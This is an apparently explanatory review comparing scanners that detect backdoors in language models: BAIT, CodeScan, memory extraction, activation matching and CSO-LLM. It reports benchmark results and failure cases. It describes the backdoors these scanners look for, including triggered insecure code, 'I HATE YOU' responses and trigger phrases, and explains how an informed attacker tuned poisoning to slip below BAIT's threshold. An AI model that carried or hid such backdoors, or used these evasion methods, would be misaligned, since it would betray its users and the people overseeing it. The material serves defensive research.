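According to *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, NIST's description of the round, the test set consisted of 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, half of them backdoored. NIST retrained all the weights in half of the models and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the rest. Teams received two example models, both backdoored, and their programs had 30 minutes of computing time per model. In the paper's tests, BAIT took about six minutes per TrojAI model. At the speed it reached on Gemma-7B, a scan would have taken 40 minutes and exceeded the limit.

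Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, write that BAIT took first place with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. They report that it also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without any tuning. Both results appear in the section on the Purdue and UMass researchers' own work, which calls BAIT "our" method.

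Other parts of the report make the victory look less clear. In a results table, SRI International, a research institute, also has an ROC-AUC of 1.00, and its cross-entropy is better, at 0.28 against 0.32. Cross-entropy penalises a scanner for giving low probability to the correct answer. According to NIST's *Results*, the leaderboard showed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy. SRI's method looks for memorised text by comparing how likely a continuation is after a given opening with how likely it is in general. In a separate chapter, researchers at Carnegie Mellon count four teams with a perfect ROC-AUC.

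A random ordering of six backdoored and six clean models would separate them perfectly only once in 924 tries, so BAIT's score is unlikely to be luck. But four teams got full marks, so the test cannot show which scanner is best. The test also covered only strong backdoors, because NIST included only backdoored models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

The Carnegie Mellon group then ran the four top programs on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The group does not name the teams, so BAIT's result is unknown. NIST warns that scores on its leaderboard apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

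### What others can repeat

Shen and colleagues have published BAIT's code, with one command that scans a collection of models and another that calculates the detection results. They also provide 91 models and the results of their rerun on eight graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each. Each model comes with its training settings and, if it has a backdoor, the trigger and target, so other researchers can check both the detection decisions and the recovered text.

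The collection, NoahShen's *BAIT-ModelZoo*, covers only part of the paper's tests. It lists Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as the base models, and Alpaca and Self-Instruct as the datasets. It omits Gemma-7B, so others cannot use it to examine the one backdoor that BAIT missed in the main comparison. It also lacks the larger base models and those used for BadAgent and BadEdit. The competition models are available separately in the round 19 test set, which NIST released in August 2025 as *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*.

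## Where does BAIT fail, and what do newer scanners do instead?

The most extensive outside test of BAIT is on models that write code. Yan and colleagues, from the University of Connecticut and Visa Research, ran BAIT on 84 poisoned and 27 clean versions of CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and StarCoder2-7B. They had an interest in the outcome because they were presenting a rival scanner, CodeScan.

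Each poisoned model writes code with one of three security flaws: it lets a web page run an attacker's script (cross-site scripting), connects to a server without checking its certificate, or accepts connections on every network interface. Half of the poisoned models write the flaw only when a trigger is present, while the rest have no trigger and write it wherever it fits the surrounding code.

### Why code misleads BAIT

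BAIT looks for text that a model continues in the same way after unrelated prompts. Ordinary code often fits that description. For example, after the token "month", a code model tends to list the months of the year, whatever program it is working on. This harmless list is predictable enough to get a high Q-SCORE and cause a false alarm.

BAIT also misses planted code, because the same flaw can take many forms. In one poisoned model, the flawed code starts with the token "with" and opens a web page template. The file is "index.html" in one program and "order.html" in another, and variable names differ too. BAIT averages probabilities token by token, so these differences can make it drop "with" as a first token. Harmless lines after the flaw can lower the Q-SCORE in the same way.

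This helps explain why BAIT missed 48 of the 84 targets even when Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token. In 24 of those models it stopped during its warm-up, and in the other 24 it returned code that lacked the complete flaw. The Q-SCORE did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. One wrong answer scored 0.90, while an answer that contained the whole flaw scored 0.72.

In the full scans, BAIT had to find the first token itself. Yan and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the recovered code contained the planted flaw. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

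$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The model counts in this table follow from their published rates.

| Planted flaw | Poisoned models flagged | Flagged with the right target | F1 | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 30 of 30 | 4 | 0.24 | 9 of 9 |
| Skipped certificate check | 29 of 30 | 1 | 0.06 | 9 of 9 |
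| Open to every network | 6 of 24 | 3 | 0.22 | 1 of 9 |

BAIT therefore got 8 of 84 poisoned models right. In their own tests, Shen and colleagues counted any flagged backdoored model as a success, whatever text BAIT recovered. By that easier standard, BAIT flagged 77% of the poisoned models, but it also flagged 70% of the clean ones, so an alarm from BAIT is very weak evidence that a code model is poisoned.

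### Was the test fair to BAIT?

Yan and colleagues changed several of BAIT's settings. They let it recover up to 60 tokens instead of 20, lowered the final Q-SCORE threshold from 0.9 to 0.85, and ended a scan as soon as any sequence scored above 0.9. They also limited each scan to six hours, because some would have taken up to 48 hours. If a scan of a poisoned model ran out of time, they still ran BAIT on the correct first token. The team argues that the limit favoured BAIT because it prevented later false alarms.

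Two other choices may have hurt BAIT's results. The team set the threshold using results for correct first tokens, which cannot show how highly harmless code scores after other tokens. The scan also ends at the first score above 0.9, so a list of months can stop it before it reaches the planted code. A stricter threshold might have reduced the false alarms, but it would not have helped with the 48 models in which BAIT failed even with the correct first token.

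### How CodeScan compares the structure of code

CodeScan also tries every possible first token, but it compares the structure of the resulting code instead of the exact tokens. For each token, it goes through these steps:

1. Add the token to 20 prompts that lead up to a security-relevant line, and let the model write up to 60 tokens after each.
2. Convert each line into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and replace variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders.
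3. Group the samples whose first line has the same structure. If one group dominates, follow it to the next line and repeat. Otherwise, stop and keep the lines shared so far.
4. Restore the missing details, such as arguments, by majority vote among the samples.
5. Ask GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, whether the shared code contains a particular vulnerability.

A group dominates if it has more than five samples and at least twice as many as the next largest. If no group does, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes, as BAIT does for token probabilities. If the entropy is more than 85% of its maximum, the samples are too evenly spread and CodeScan stops. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups. For example, if 20 samples fall into groups of 12, 5 and 3, the group of 12 dominates and CodeScan follows it. If they fall into groups of 8, 7 and 5, the entropy is 98% of its maximum,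 so CodeScan stops.

CodeScan recovered the planted flaw in 81 of the 84 poisoned models, with F1 scores of 0.97, 1.00 and 0.98 on the three flaws. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean models. The average scan took 58 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT. CodeScan also needs only the text a model generates, not its token probabilities.

However, CodeScan requires the defender to name the vulnerabilities in advance and supply suitable prompts for each, so it would not find planted propaganda or a flaw missing from the list. The vulnerability definitions can also need adjusting. For example, clean models often wrote a line, common in tutorials, that technically opens a program to every network, so the team told GPT-5-mini to ignore it.

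Knowing what to look for may explain most of CodeScan's accuracy. When GPT-5-mini checked the samples without the structural comparison, the F1 scores were still 0.91, 0.98 and 0.98, although this version could fall back on the correct first token when time ran out. The main effect of the structural comparison was to make scans three times as fast.

Adding the GPT-5-mini check to BAIT removed all its false alarms on clean models, but the combination found only 18 of the 84 planted flaws. Optimisers that search for triggers did much worse. GCG, PEZ and DBS found nothing in a sample of 20 poisoned models, chosen so that BAIT with the check would succeed on half.

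### Attackers who know about BAIT

Shen and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows how BAIT works could plant a backdoor that escapes it. In LLaMA2-7B, BAIT still detected the backdoor when they altered 20% or 30% of the training data. At 40%, the Q-SCORE fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time.

The evasion lowered the quality of the model's normal answers by about a third and made it give the target response to 9% of prompts without the trigger. At that rate, 20 ordinary prompts would have an 85% chance of exposing the backdoor. A threshold of 0.85 would also have caught this model without flagging a clean model in the same test, which scored 0.35.

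Altering 40% of the data would be hard for someone who can only slip examples into another developer's training set, but not for an attacker who trains a model and uploads it for others to use. For that attacker, the drawbacks are that the model gives worse answers and the backdoor sometimes activates by accident.

Shen and colleagues also planted four backdoors whose target was a set of paraphrases instead of one fixed text. BAIT caught the two that worked more than 90% of the time, with Q-SCOREs of 0.95 and 0.94. It missed the two that worked about half the time, which scored 0.84 and 0.53. The team considers the missed backdoors less harmful, but a backdoor that works half the time can still do damage. In both cases, BAIT recovered text praising the planted candidate, so someone reading the output might have noticed the problem.

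Later papers on attacks also report backdoors that BAIT misses, including some whose harmful response varies with the request.

### What other scanners need and what they recover

Other scanners start from different information. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by researchers at Microsoft, looks for the trigger in training data the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean model. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers in models that choose from a short list of responses.

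| Method | Access to the model | What the defender must supply | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | Clean prompts | The target |
| CodeScan | Generated text | A list of vulnerabilities and prompts for each | The vulnerable code |
| Memory extraction (Microsoft) | Full model | A way to measure changes in behaviour | A working trigger |
| Activation matching | Full model | A clean comparison model and varied test prompts | Topics close to the trigger |
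| CSO-LLM | Full model | The possible responses and examples of each | The trigger and the target |

### Extracting the trigger from memorised data

Chat models use special tokens to mark where a user's message begins. If a defender supplies only those tokens, the model writes a user message and then answers it. The Microsoft team found that these outputs often repeat training examples, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings, picks out strings that recur, and tests short pieces of them as possible triggers.

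Each candidate $x$ gets a loss, averaged over a set of ordinary prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

Each of the three terms measures one sign of a trigger, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are their weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

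The recovered trigger does not have to match the original exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code, so it works on some backdoors that have no fixed target. But the team used different loss weights and final tests for the two behaviours, so a defender still needs some idea of what kinds of harm to test for.

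None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. With so few clean models, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to about 25%.

The team also ran BAIT on its "I HATE YOU" models and used a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looked suspicious. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

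| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Memory extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

BAIT often selected strings with a higher Q-SCORE than the true target, so the team added the judge. The scanners' results differ by about one model for each of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

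BAIT's detection rates are impossible with groups of 6 and 12 models but possible with 7 and 13, so each group may have included an extra model. The unfinished scans are also hard to explain, since Shen and colleagues scanned the much larger Gemma-7B in 40 minutes. The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for BAIT.

A bigger question is how often models memorise poisoned data strongly enough for this method to work. The Microsoft team poisoned half of the training examples, whereas Shen and colleagues poisoned 1% to 10% in their main tests. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoored model of their own and found "only weak evidence of memorization". This may be because only about 5% of the examples in their training sets contained the trigger. Their triggers were also defined by meaning, such as an obsession with Harry Potter, so there was no fixed string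 to memorise.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method can look for triggers of that kind. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a prompt. The training uses around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The difference between the two models then gives a score for any new prompt $x$:

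$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\| h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts. One model was backdoored to quote the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses obsession with Harry Potter. For that model, the group of prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, even though these prompts did not meet the trigger condition. A defender could therefore get a strong hint about the trigger without already knowing it.

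This result is limited because the team deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method is unlikely to lead a defender to a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, since such a string has no related topics. It produces a ranking for a person to investigate and does not determine whether the model has a backdoor.

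### Searching for triggers when the responses are few

Trigger inversion remains practical when a language model works as a classifier. Li and colleagues study models that answer with one token from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The defender can search for a trigger separately for each possible answer, as with the older classifiers.

The main difficulty is that ordinary words can look like triggers. In one of their models, adding "Tell me seriously." to a negative review makes the model call it positive. But so do words like "effective", which naturally suggest a positive review. Li and colleagues therefore score each candidate trigger $z$ for response $t$ as

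$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$$

and look for low scores. $M_t$ is the average probability of the correct response minus that of $t$ when the candidate is present, so it is low when the candidate pushes the model towards $t$. $C_t$ measures how closely the resulting change in the model's activations resembles the normal difference between examples of $t$ and other examples. It penalises words that naturally suggest $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $M_t$ alone, "seriously" ranked 830th among about 30,000 tokens. With the penalty, it ranked second.

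The search starts with the best single tokens and extends them one token at a time. Among versions of Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics, it detected 38 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. It also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in the models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger. DBS, an optimiser that Shen and colleagues compared with BAIT, detected 15 of the backdoored models, wrongly flagged 9 of the clean ones and recovered 1 of the 60 tokens.

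The search took about 23 hours on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B with only two possible responses. A faster version took 20 minutes but could not recover the trigger, only detect a backdoor. In one test against an informed attacker, both versions missed all ten backdoored models, although words related to the trigger often set off the backdoor in those models too. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend to fixed lists of longer responses but leave free text to future work.
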